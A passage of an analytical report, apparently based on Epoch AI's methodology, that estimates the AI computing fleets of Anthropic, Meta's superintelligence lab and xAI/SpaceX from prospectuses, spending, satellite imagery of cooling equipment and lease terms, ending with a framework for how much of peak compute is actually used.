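The last row is hard to reconcile with the December estimate. At any price above $2.15, Anthropic would have had fewer chips in spring than the 1.19 million H100e estimated for the end of 2025. Such a drop is unlikely because Anthropic rents mainly on long contracts and was short of computing the whole time. A range of 1.3 to 2.1 million H100e is therefore reasonable if the December estimate is about right.

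Third-quarter spending is harder to convert into H100e. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its amended prospectus, attributed $5.0 billion of the quarter's costs to short-term contracts and said that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much more. If all the capacity cost $1.50 per H100e-hour, the quarter's $9.9 billion would rent 3.0 million H100e. If the short-term capacity cost $3.00 instead, the total would be 2.2 million.

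The second quarter probably included some of this expensive capacity too. Excluding the short-term contracts, the third-quarter cost was $4.9 billion, less than the total for the second quarter. Unless the multi-year contracts shrank, part of the second-quarter cost must have been for short-term computing, which makes the $1.20 row in the table less likely.

The problem will grow in the near term and shrink later. Anthropic expects to use more short-term computing at first, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. It later plans to replace this capacity through Anthropic Direct, a programme of dedicated data centres that Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Partners will provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them. Cloud rental prices may then be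 a poor guide to what it pays.

Revenue would be an even worse basis for an estimate. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its computing costs grew 3.8-fold. Assuming that the fleet grew in step with revenue would have overstated its growth several times over.

### Claude sold through cloud companies

Businesses can buy access to Claude from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. When a customer buys through one of these cloud companies, Anthropic books the full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. Anthropic also pays for the chips that run Claude for these customers. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI booked only its own share as revenue and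 Microsoft paid for the chips.

Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounting, so it counts these chips as Anthropic's but doesn't count the equivalent chips at Microsoft as OpenAI's. To estimate how much this matters, it uses a report that Anthropic paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales. The cloud companies reportedly get about half of the gross margin, so if that margin is 40% to 80%, they would keep 20% to 40% of the revenue. Total sales through them would then be $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, and Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion. Because Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training, the chips serving customers who buy through cloud companies would be about 10% of its fleet.

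Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025, far below the 40% at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. At a lower margin, the same $360 million would correspond to more sales and more chips, so the estimate above may be too low. The margin had risen to 85% by the first half of 2026, so the 2025 average depends on how quickly it rose in the second half of 2025.

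Removing 10% lowers Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 from 1.19 million to 1.07 million H100e, or from 68% to 61% of OpenAI's. This adjustment makes sense only if OpenAI included such chips when it estimated 1.4 GW for Anthropic, and no one outside OpenAI knows whether it did. The spending figures, by contrast, should include these chips, because Anthropic pays for them.

### What the prospectus leaves out

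Anthropic lists Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD in the prospectus as the chips it uses, but as Tom's Hardware points out, it gives no gigawatts or percentages for any of them. It also doesn't divide its payments to Amazon between Trainium and NVIDIA chips. A gigawatt figure would replace the OpenAI memo, which causes most of the uncertainty in the 2025 estimate, and chip shares would allow a separate price for each type.

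The prospectus gives more detail about how Anthropic uses its computing. Serving paying customers took at most 44% of the cost in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion (66%) of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026. These shares of cost match shares of FLOP only if the average price per FLOP is the same for all kinds of work.

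Anthropic also describes its largest contracts, some of which identify the chips:

| Supplier | Chips | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161 billion in rent | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121 billion | To 2033 |
| SpaceX | NVIDIA | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | To 2036 |
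| Microsoft | NVIDIA | At least $45 billion | To 2033 |

These amounts can't show the current mix of chips, because most of the capacity has yet to arrive. The contracts also differ in what they cover. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic, so the rent presumably excludes the buildings and electricity that a cloud company includes in its price. A billion dollars in rent would then cover more chips than a billion dollars spent on cloud computing.

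Commitments of all kinds in Anthropic's amended prospectus came to about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $901 billion for a later version. About half of the money is due after 2030. The nearest-term portion is $69.8 billion due in the 12 months from October 2026, according to Sacra, which cites the amendment. At $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, that amount would rent an average of 3.2 to 5.3 million H100e over the period. Late deliveries would lower this estimate, and new short-term contracts would raise it.

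## Meta: a stated chip count and an unknown division of its use

Unlike Google, Meta has published a figure for its whole fleet of AI chips. In January 2024 it forecast that it would have nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. But its AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), shares the fleet with the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta doesn't publish how it divides the chips between them.

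### The forecast of 600,000

On 18 January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, forecast on Instagram and Threads that the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year and "almost 600,000 H100s equivalents of compute if you include other GPUs" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*). He repeated both numbers on an earnings call two weeks later. In a March post about its training clusters, Meta (2024) wrote that it was "aiming" for both.

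Other accounts soon dropped the H100-equivalent unit. Reuters' *Meta bringing together AI research and product teams* (2024) reported a plan for about 600,000 GPUs in total. According to TweakTown's *Meta using over 100,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs for Llama 4*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later credited Meta with more than 600,000 H100s. Neither version matches the post, which implies that GPUs other than H100s had to supply about 250,000 H100e. If those had all been A100s, at 0.32 H100e each, Meta would have needed about 790,000 of them.

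The forecast is good evidence of what Meta intended to buy, but most of the chips had yet to arrive. According to data from the research firm Omdia, cited by Tom's Hardware, Meta had procured about 150,000 NVIDIA GPUs, so even if all of these were H100s, at least 200,000 more were to come. Zuckerberg also didn't specify whether Meta would "have" the chips once it had paid for them or once they were running. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 829,000 H100e at the end of 2024 but had only 562,000 in operation.

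Epoch AI's figure for Meta's NVIDIA chips alone is 603,000 H100e, which looks like a striking confirmation of the forecast. Whether it is one depends on how we read Zuckerberg's post:

| What Meta's 600,000 might cover | Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024, H100e | Difference from 600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips bought | 603,000 | Under 1% |
| NVIDIA and AMD chips bought | 829,000 | 38% higher |
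| NVIDIA and AMD chips running | 562,000 | 6% lower |

The first row is not the most natural reading, because Zuckerberg included "other GPUs" in his count and Tom's Hardware reports that Meta was buying AMD's MI300 at the time. A slide in *AI Infra at Meta* (Bland, 2025) supports the first row, because it gives a figure of over 600,000 H100e for Meta's NVIDIA chips alone. But Bland, a research scientist at Meta, cites the March 2024 post for this number, so the slide isn't a new count. The slide dates from August 2025, when Meta's NVIDIA fleet was probably about twice that size.

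The third row would also match well, although the interval for the operational fleet runs from 368,000 to 778,000. On the second reading, either Meta bought far more than it had forecast or Epoch AI's estimate is too high. The forecast and the estimate also may not be independent, since Epoch AI uses company disclosures when it divides chip sales among buyers. The comparison still makes a fleet of 200,000 or two million H100e very unlikely.

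A later target is harder to use because it counts chips, not H100 equivalents. Constellation Research's *Meta ups its 2025 spending on AI, data centers* mentions a plan to end 2025 with 1.3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.31 million H100e owned at that date would mean an average of 1.8 H100e per GPU, and its estimate of the operational fleet would mean 1.3. Both averages are possible for a mix of Hoppers (1 H100e each) and Blackwells (about 2.5 each).

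### The fleet at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's model of Meta follows the same steps as its model of Google, then adds the computing that Meta rented from cloud companies.

| Step | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips owned, H100e | 603,000 | 1.84 million | 1.42–2.37 million |
| AMD chips owned, H100e | 220,000 | 458,000 | 344,000–614,000 |
| Owned fleet, H100e | 829,000 | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million |
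| Operational fleet, H100e | 562,000 | 1.72 million | 1.31–2.29 million |
| Laboratory's share | 45% | 52% | 33–81% |
| Laboratory's part of the operational fleet, H100e | 248,000 | 892,000 | 531,000–1.52 million |
| Rented computing, H100e | | 91,000 | 0–279,000 |
| Laboratory's total, H100e | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1.64 million |

AMD's chips made up about a fifth of Meta's fleet at the end of 2025, and Meta was one of AMD's largest customers. Epoch AI estimates that all buyers owned 544,000 H100e of AMD's Instinct GPUs at the end of 2024, and that Meta had 40% of them, with a range of 30–56%. The model leaves out Meta's own chip, MTIA, because Meta had relatively few in 2025.

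The model also applies the same MSL share to Meta's NVIDIA and AMD chips, though the actual shares may differ. The large training clusters Meta has described use NVIDIA GPUs. If MSL had half of the NVIDIA chips but only a quarter of the AMD chips, its share of the whole fleet would be 45%.

Uncertainty about the laboratory's share accounts for about 70% of the variance, on a logarithmic scale, in the estimate of MSL's part of the operational fleet. Even a perfect count of Meta's chips would therefore narrow the final interval only modestly.

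### Why feeds and advertisements need AI chips

Each time someone opens an app, a recommendation system predicts how likely they are to watch or click on each of many candidate videos and advertisements. Meta now does this with large transformers, the kind of neural network that underlies language models, so the same chips suit both. Epoch AI notes that Meta trains these models on thousands of GPUs. Running them takes many more calculations than training them, since by 2024 Meta was executing AI models hundreds of trillions of times a day across its services.

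The recommendation systems also earn Meta money. Its advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, so a change that raised revenue by 1% would be worth $2 billion. That would rent 170,000 H100e for a year at $1.34 per H100e-hour, a typical price on long contracts in 2025. This explains why Meta might give the systems hundreds of thousands of H100e, but it doesn't show how many they use, because the benefit of adding more could shrink quickly.

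Meta has planned for both uses together since before the forecast. According to the transcript of Meta's February 2024 call, Zuckerberg said the company had too few GPUs for Reels, its short-video feed, and that he then decided to build enough for Reels and another AI service of the same size. The spare capacity became useful when Meta turned to language models. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*, Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2025 that Meta would use the extra computing capacity for recommendations and advertisements if progress at the frontier was slower than hoped.

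Moving chips between the two uses is not always easy. According to Mujtaba's *Meta’s Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA’s Blackwell GB200 NVL72*, Meta's clusters had around 6,000 GPUs in 2022 and mostly ran recommendation jobs on 128 to 512 of them at a time. A year later, language models needed clusters of 16,000 to 24,000 GPUs, and then 100,000. A large cluster can run many small recommendation jobs, but a collection of small clusters can't easily train one very large model. Baxtel's *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (2025) reports that Meta had to clear out buildings that were in use and move thousands of racks to assemble 129,000 H100s across five neighbouring data centres.

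### What the capital-spending remark leaves open

The only company statement that bears directly on the split is about spending. In its results of 29 January 2025, Meta (2025) forecast capital expenditure of $60–65 billion for the year and added that the majority would "continue to be directed to our core business". Because the statement covers spending and not chips specifically, it does not establish that recommendation systems got more than half of the new AI chips.

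The conclusion doesn't follow, because Meta's capital expenditure also pays for things other than AI. Epoch AI divides the spending into generative AI, AI for the core business, and everything else, and counts the last two as "core business". Suppose 70% of the spending goes to AI and the core business gets 51% of the total. The 30% that has nothing to do with AI belongs to the core business, which leaves 21% for recommendation systems. Their share of the AI spending is then 21 ÷ 70, or 30%, and generative AI gets the other 70%. In general,

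recommendation systems' share of AI spending = (c + a − 1) ÷ a

where a is the share of capital expenditure that goes to AI and c is the core business's share of the total. Meta has given neither number. "The majority" only means that c is above 50%, and it could be much higher:

| AI's share of capital expenditure | Core business gets 51% | Core business gets 65% | Core business gets 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
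| 60% | 18% | 42% | 67% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 39% | 56% | 75% |
| 100% | 51% | 65% | 80% |

Recommendation systems could therefore have received anything from under a fifth to four fifths of the AI spending, a range no narrower than Epoch AI's for the split. The remark does rule out generative AI having received nearly all of Meta's investment.

It was also a forecast, and Meta changed course a few months later. It spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and it also hired researchers from its rivals and set up MSL. When Meta (2025) reported its second-quarter results, it expected to spend $66–72 billion in 2025. It attributed the further growth in spending planned for 2026 to its "artificial intelligence efforts and business operations", without ranking the two.

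### Clusters and analysts' estimates

Meta's training clusters give a lower bound for 2024. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, which is at least 18% of the 562,000 H100e in operation at the end of the year. Meta had already built two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, one of which it used for Llama 3. If these were separate from the larger cluster, the three together made up about 27% of the operational fleet. The chips that ran finished models for users would add to this share.

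Epoch AI concludes that a share above 20% is very likely for 2024 and uses a range of 25–80%. The lower end seems well supported if the frontier team had the large cluster to itself. Epoch AI thinks it did but isn't certain, and the largest Llama 4 training run that Meta disclosed used only 32,000 H100s. The clusters are weak evidence for the share at the end of 2025, because 100,000 H100s were by then only 6% of the operational fleet.

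The other evidence comes from analysts. In mid-2025, some estimated in passing on a podcast that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, which would leave 40–50% for frontier AI. SemiAnalysis attributes roughly half of the computing capacity Meta added in 2025 to MSL.

If MSL received half of the roughly 1.16 million H100e that Meta added to its operational fleet in 2025, it gained about 580,000. Adding the 248,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2024 gives MSL 48% of the fleet at the end of 2025. But SemiAnalysis assigns MSL only a small part of Meta's computing in 2024, and if that part was close to zero, MSL's share at the end of 2025 falls to 34%. Either share would be higher if Meta also moved older chips from recommendation systems to MSL.

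Both estimates point to a share slightly below Epoch AI's median of 52%. The argument for a higher share is that Meta's priorities had shifted by December. Zuckerberg promised MSL "industry-leading levels of compute and by far the greatest compute per researcher", but a small team could have the greatest compute per researcher with a modest number of chips. In October 2025, Meta (2025) still described industry-leading compute as something it was building. Epoch AI calls its own range "vibe-sy". A median of 45% would be just as defensible and would lower the laboratory's total to about 870,000 H100e.

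### Rented capacity

Meta began signing large contracts with cloud companies in the second half of 2025:

| Supplier | Reported value | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion, to the end of 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion over six years | $1.6 billion |
| Oracle (not officially confirmed) | $20 billion, length unknown | $3.3 billion if it lasts six years |
| Nebius | $3 billion over five years | $0.6 billion |

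At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the full $7–8 billion a year would rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, but little of this capacity was running in December. CoreWeave's chief executive said its share would start in 2026. CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of that year was about $2 billion. No customer apart from the top two, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for more than 10% of it, so Meta was paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the eventual rate.

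Epoch AI assumes a 25% chance that Meta was renting no compute at the end of 2025, and otherwise that it was spending at a rate of $0.5–3.5 billion a year. For simplicity, Epoch AI assigns all the rented compute, a median of 91,000 H100e, to MSL. Even if Meta had used it all for recommendations, MSL's total would fall by only 9%.

### Annual capacity and the comparison with OpenAI

If MSL's computing grew exponentially from 248,000 to 996,000 H100e during 2025, it averaged 538,000. Its annual peak capacity would have been 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, about the same as Anthropic's 3.5 × 10²⁸. Using the low ends of the two year-end intervals gives 1.9 × 10²⁸, and using the high ends gives 5.9 × 10²⁸. Meta reorganised its AI work around MSL only in mid-2025, so MSL may have gained much of its share late in the year, and the true figure could be below the central estimate.

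Meta's whole operational fleet had an annual capacity of 6.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than OpenAI's 5.6 × 10²⁸. The two fleets were almost equal at the end of the year, at 1.72 and 1.74 million H100e. MSL would have matched OpenAI only if it had used about 96% of Meta's running chips as well as all the rented ones. The claim that MSL had less computing capacity than OpenAI is therefore much more reliable than either estimate on its own.

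### Meta's statements in 2026

In October 2026, Meta (2026) narrowed its forecast of capital expenditure for the year to $135–145 billion, about double the roughly $70 billion it spent in 2025. Its owned fleet grew by about 1.5 million H100e in 2025. At the same ratio of growth to spending, $140 billion would add 3 million and bring the total to more than 5 million by the end of 2026. This projection is rough because the money also pays for buildings that will open later, and newer chips provide more computing per dollar.

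Meta also plans to deploy "millions" of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and their successors, Rubin, according to Converge Digest's *Meta and NVIDIA Deepen Co-Design Across CPUs, GPUs and AI Networking*. A million Blackwells would provide about 2.5 million H100e, more than all the chips Meta owned at the end of 2025. Without a completion date, the plan is less useful than the 2024 forecast, which named a year.

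The newest evidence on how Meta allocates its chips concerns Muse, the AI product it launched in the third quarter of 2026 with a model it calls its first frontier model. Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026) quotes Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, as saying that Muse needs so much computing that attracting more users "will require significant investment". She expected the total cost of serving users to rise, even though Meta aimed to make its computing more than ten times as cost-efficient over the next year. If both happen in the same year, the amount of computing work would have to grow more than tenfold. Frontier AI's share of Meta's chips has therefore probably risen since 2025, though advertising still uses some of them, and Meta may also begin renting some of its computing to outside customers.

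## xAI: counting chips at known sites

xAI develops the Grok models. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026, so Epoch AI now lists it as SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, xAI had most of its chips in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Musk and SpaceX have stated how many chips the sites hold, so an estimator can add them up without working back from electricity or spending.

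The company seems to have few of its own chips elsewhere. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June 2026 version of its prospectus, lists about 1.0 GW of computing power at the two sites combined. Epoch AI points out that SpaceX also reported 1.0 GW for the whole company on 31 March. Site counts work less well for companies with many buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its data-centre database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30–79%), and companies often keep secret who uses a building.

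### From a satellite image to a chip count

Chips turn their electricity into heat. At a modern AI data centre, the cooling equipment usually stands beside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units, and estimates the capacity of each from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it covers. It derived these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then estimates the site's IT power:

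IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is above 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing the IT power by the watts per chip gives the number of chips, as in the estimate for OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists what dated images of the site showed. On 8 September 2025 the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. At about 2,090 watts of IT power per GB200, that would support 96,000 GB200s, or 242,000 H100e. SpaceX later gave the number of chips as about 110,000, so an estimate from the image alone would have been 13% too low.

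The method is usually less accurate than that. According to the product specifications, a unit's capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, or 68,000 to 134,000 chips for this image. Where other evidence on power existed, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data.

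Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Outsiders would find it hard to check how equipment is identified because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes, Epoch AI's public methodology doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

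Even with the right power figure, an estimator still needs to know the chip type. If the company hasn't named its chips, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier.

Cooling capacity also sets only an upper limit on the chips in operation, because some racks may still be empty. Images are therefore more useful for identifying exaggerated claims than for confirming chip counts. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that when Musk announced the site had reached 1 GW, an image published by Epoch AI suggested cooling for only about 350 MW.

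### Permits and SpaceX's filings

Data centres normally need air-quality permits for their backup generators and for any gas turbines. The applications often list the number and capacity of the machines, and sometimes include the building plans. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power, but at more and more of the largest AI sites it is much lower. Permits can also help check estimates made from images. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

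Permits are a weaker guide to how much power xAI uses in Memphis. xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. The Decoder reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found xAI had been running turbines in violation of federal law. Counting only properly permitted turbines could therefore have missed power that xAI was already using.

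The most useful document is the prospectus, in which SpaceX gives chips and megawatts for individual clusters:

| Cluster | Chips | Power, MW | Watts per chip | Time to bring online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first cluster | 100,000 H100 | 130 | 1,300 | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 110,000 GB200 | 210 | 1,910 | 91 days |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 | 2,000 | 64 days |
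| Colossus 2, next phase | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 | About 1,800 | Not stated |

The watts per chip show that by a "GB200 processor" SpaceX means one GPU, not a superchip with two. A server needs 1,833 watts for each GB200 GPU, close to the 1,910 in the table. With 110,000 superchips, the cluster would have needed about 400 MW. The match also suggests that the cluster's power figure covers only the servers, so Epoch AI multiplies it by 1.14 to allow for other IT equipment and gets 239 MW of IT power for the 110,000 GB200s.

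SpaceX's company-wide power totals must cover more than the servers. The servers at Colossus 1 and in the first two clusters of Colossus 2 need about 740 MW, less than the 1.0 GW reported for March 2026. Multiplying by the same 1.14 and by a PUE of 1.2 for cooling gives 1.01 GW. Totals for other dates are also higher than the estimated server power. Fortune (2026) reports 1.4 GW for the end of June 2026 and 400 MW a year earlier, which are 1.2 and 1.3 times the estimates. Treating the 1.0 GW as server power would probably overstate capacity by about 350,000 H100e.

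### The count for December 2025

Epoch AI adds up the fleet as follows:

| Part of the fleet | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Hoppers | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Colossus 1, GB200s | 30,000 | 76,000 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 110,000 | 278,000 |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 0 to 110,000 | 0 (90% interval 0–160,000) |
| Rented chips | Not published | 61,000 (30,000–122,000) |
| Total | | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) |

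The count for Colossus 1 agrees with *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), which also puts the site at about 300 MW. That estimate probably relies on many of the same company statements, so the agreement is only a limited check.

Rented chips are the least documented part of xAI's computing capacity. In 2024 xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, and it may have kept them, since cloud contracts often last several years. SpaceX reports that "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but it doesn't publish its cloud bill separately, and much of the increase was presumably for its own buildings and networks. Epoch AI concludes that xAI was spending $1–2 billion a year on cloud computing, enough to rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour each. It then widens that H100e range a little.

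The larger question is whether any of the second cluster at Colossus 2 was running by 31 December. Epoch AI puts the chance at one in three. SpaceX took 64 days to bring the cluster online, but the prospectus gives no start date. If the work began on 19 October, when images suggested that the first cluster was ready, it would have finished on 22 December. But a large array of cooling fans was only "almost complete" on 13 January, and the first image of the array in operation dates from 6 April. The whole cluster is therefore unlikely to have been running in December, though part of it may have been. If the estimate of 350 MW of cooling comes from the January image, the site had over 100 MW more cooling than its first cluster needed, enough for about two fifths of the second.

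SpaceX's spending also suggests that the second cluster came later. Its AI business's capital expenditure was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the first cluster would have cost about $9.1 billion, the GB200s at Colossus 1 about $2.4 billion and the second cluster about $9.5 billion. The 2025 spending covers the first two with little left over, and adding the first quarter of 2026 nearly covers all three. This is a rough check, because companies can pay for equipment after they start using it or lease it instead.

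### Why Epoch AI published two totals

The documentation gives 635,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's launch post of 9 September 2026 gives 615,000, with a 90% interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The changelog lists only the initial release on 3 September and doesn't mention the difference. The figures for the other four developers are the same in both places, so random variation between runs of the whole simulation is an unlikely cause, and the model for xAI itself must have changed.

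The 554,000 H100e at Colossus 1 and the first cluster of Colossus 2, plus the 61,000 rented, add up to exactly 615,000, so the launch post probably used a version of the model that left out the second cluster. The lower end of the published interval is below 554,000, which the documentation treats as a fixed minimum, so that version must also have allowed for errors in the Colossus count. An error of about 10% either way, combined with the range for rented chips, gives roughly 550,000 to 700,000, which is nearly the same as the published interval.

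In its documentation, Epoch AI treats the Colossus count as exact and adds the chance that a second cluster was partly running, which raises the median by 20,000 H100e and the upper end by 87,000. The estimate should also allow for some error in the Colossus count, because SpaceX's chip numbers are approximate and some of the chips may not have been working. Including both the second cluster and this error would give an interval of roughly 560,000 to 800,000 H100e, with a median still near 635,000.

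### A narrow interval that depends on dates

In the documentation, the upper end of xAI's interval is 1.3 times the lower end. The ratio is 1.7 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Anthropic, 2.5 for DeepMind and 2.7 for Meta's laboratory. Widening xAI's interval to allow for errors in the Colossus count raises its ratio only to 1.4.

The estimate for xAI avoids the steps that cause most of the uncertainty in the estimates for other developers. SpaceX has stated the number and type of chips, so Epoch AI doesn't have to derive them from power or spending. It also doesn't have to divide the chips between a laboratory and its parent company, because it assumes that xAI used all of Colossus until May 2026. That assumption may slightly overstate xAI's capacity, because Epoch AI makes no deduction for any chips that X, the social network in the same business, uses to recommend posts.

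Most of the remaining uncertainty is about when chips started running. Without the second cluster, the interval in the documentation would be about 584,000 to 676,000, less than half as wide. The estimate for the end of 2024, 203,000 H100e (171,000–237,000), is uncertain for the same reason. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 to 2 September 2024 and the full 200,000 to 17 February 2025, and assumes that about two thirds of the second 100,000 were running at New Year. xAI claims in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it doubled the cluster in 92 days. If those days began on 2 September, the doubling would have finished on 3 December, and the fleet at New Year would have been about 236,000 H100e. The February date fits the claim only if the 92 days began in mid-November.

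Dates matter even more for annual capacity. Since the approximate opening dates are known, there is no need to assume a growth curve for the whole fleet:

| Chips and assumed dates | Average over 2025, H100e |
|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Hoppers: 167,000 on 1 January, 200,000 from 17 February | 198,000 |
| Colossus 1, GB200s: from 1 July (a guess) | 38,000 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster: from 19 October | 56,000 |
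| Rented chips: steady growth from 34,000 to 61,000 | 48,000 |
| Total | 340,000 |

This gives an annual peak capacity of 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, less than 40% of OpenAI's 5.6 × 10²⁸. Assuming exponential growth between the two year-end fleets would instead give 2.4 × 10²⁸. If Colossus 2 had started on 8 September instead of 19 October, its 110,000 chips would have added 0.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 9% of the total, without changing the December chip count.

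### The leases of 2026

Until May 2026, the same company owned Colossus and was its main user. That month SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, which has 230,000 GPUs, so the remaining 95,000 or so must be at Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029. SpaceX had to deliver them by 30 September, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes both leases as a way for SpaceX to earn money from unused capacity.

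By June, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100e, which with Colossus 1 makes 1.39 million. If SpaceX delivered Google's chips on time, and if they are Blackwells at Colossus 2, this fleet would be divided as follows in October:

| SpaceX's chips | User | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Anthropic | 276,000 |
| Colossus 2, about 95,000 GPUs | Anthropic | 240,000 |
| Colossus 2, about 110,000 GPUs | Google | 278,000 |
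| Rest of Colossus 2 | Mostly xAI and the coding company Cursor | 594,000 |

Adding SpaceX's 1.39 million H100e to the fleets available to Anthropic and Google would count 794,000 H100e twice, more than half of what SpaceX owns. It is just as easy to subtract too little. Epoch AI puts the capacity left for xAI in mid-2026, before Google's lease began, at about 1.1 million H100e, but it deducts only Colossus 1. Also deducting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 leaves about 870,000.

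The opposite error is to leave the rented chips out of the fleet of the company that uses them. An estimate of Google's capacity based on its chip purchases would omit the 110,000 GPUs. The Next Web reports that Google wants them to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, so they would count towards DeepMind's computing under Epoch AI's definition.

Estimating the number of rented chips from the payments would also give the wrong number. Anthropic pays about $3.30 per H100e-hour and Google about $4.50, while three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. At $1.50, the $15 billion Anthropic pays each year would rent 1.1 million H100e, more than twice what it gets.

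The user of a chip can also change during a year, so a table that lists only the current user can credit earlier capacity to the wrong developer. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in the entries for September 2024 and February 2025, when xAI was using it. Colossus 1 has an annual peak capacity of 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If Anthropic took over on 1 June 2026, midway through the two months in which SpaceX phased in the capacity, about 0.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP of that year's total counts towards xAI and 1.0 × 10²⁸ towards Anthropic. The split could change again before 2029, because either company can end the lease with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

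## Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3: how much of the peak is used

The developers' annual capacities, such as 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP for OpenAI in 2025, are peaks, and Epoch AI doesn't model what share of the peak the developers use. Two companies have published enough to calculate that share for a single training run: Meta for Llama 3 405B and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek has also released one day of figures from the service that answers its users. There is much less evidence about the share used across a developer's whole fleet of chips.

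### Three losses that multiply

A chip can fall short of its peak because it has no job, because its job has stalled, or because the job runs more slowly than the chip's rating allows. The losses combine as

delivered FLOP = peak capacity × assigned share × productive share × MFU

The assigned share is the part of the fleet's chip-hours that goes to jobs. The productive share is the part of those hours in which the jobs make lasting progress. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak performance that goes into the arithmetic the model itself requires, measured while the job is running. If the three are 90%, 90% and 40%, multiplying them shows that the fleet delivers 32% of its peak.

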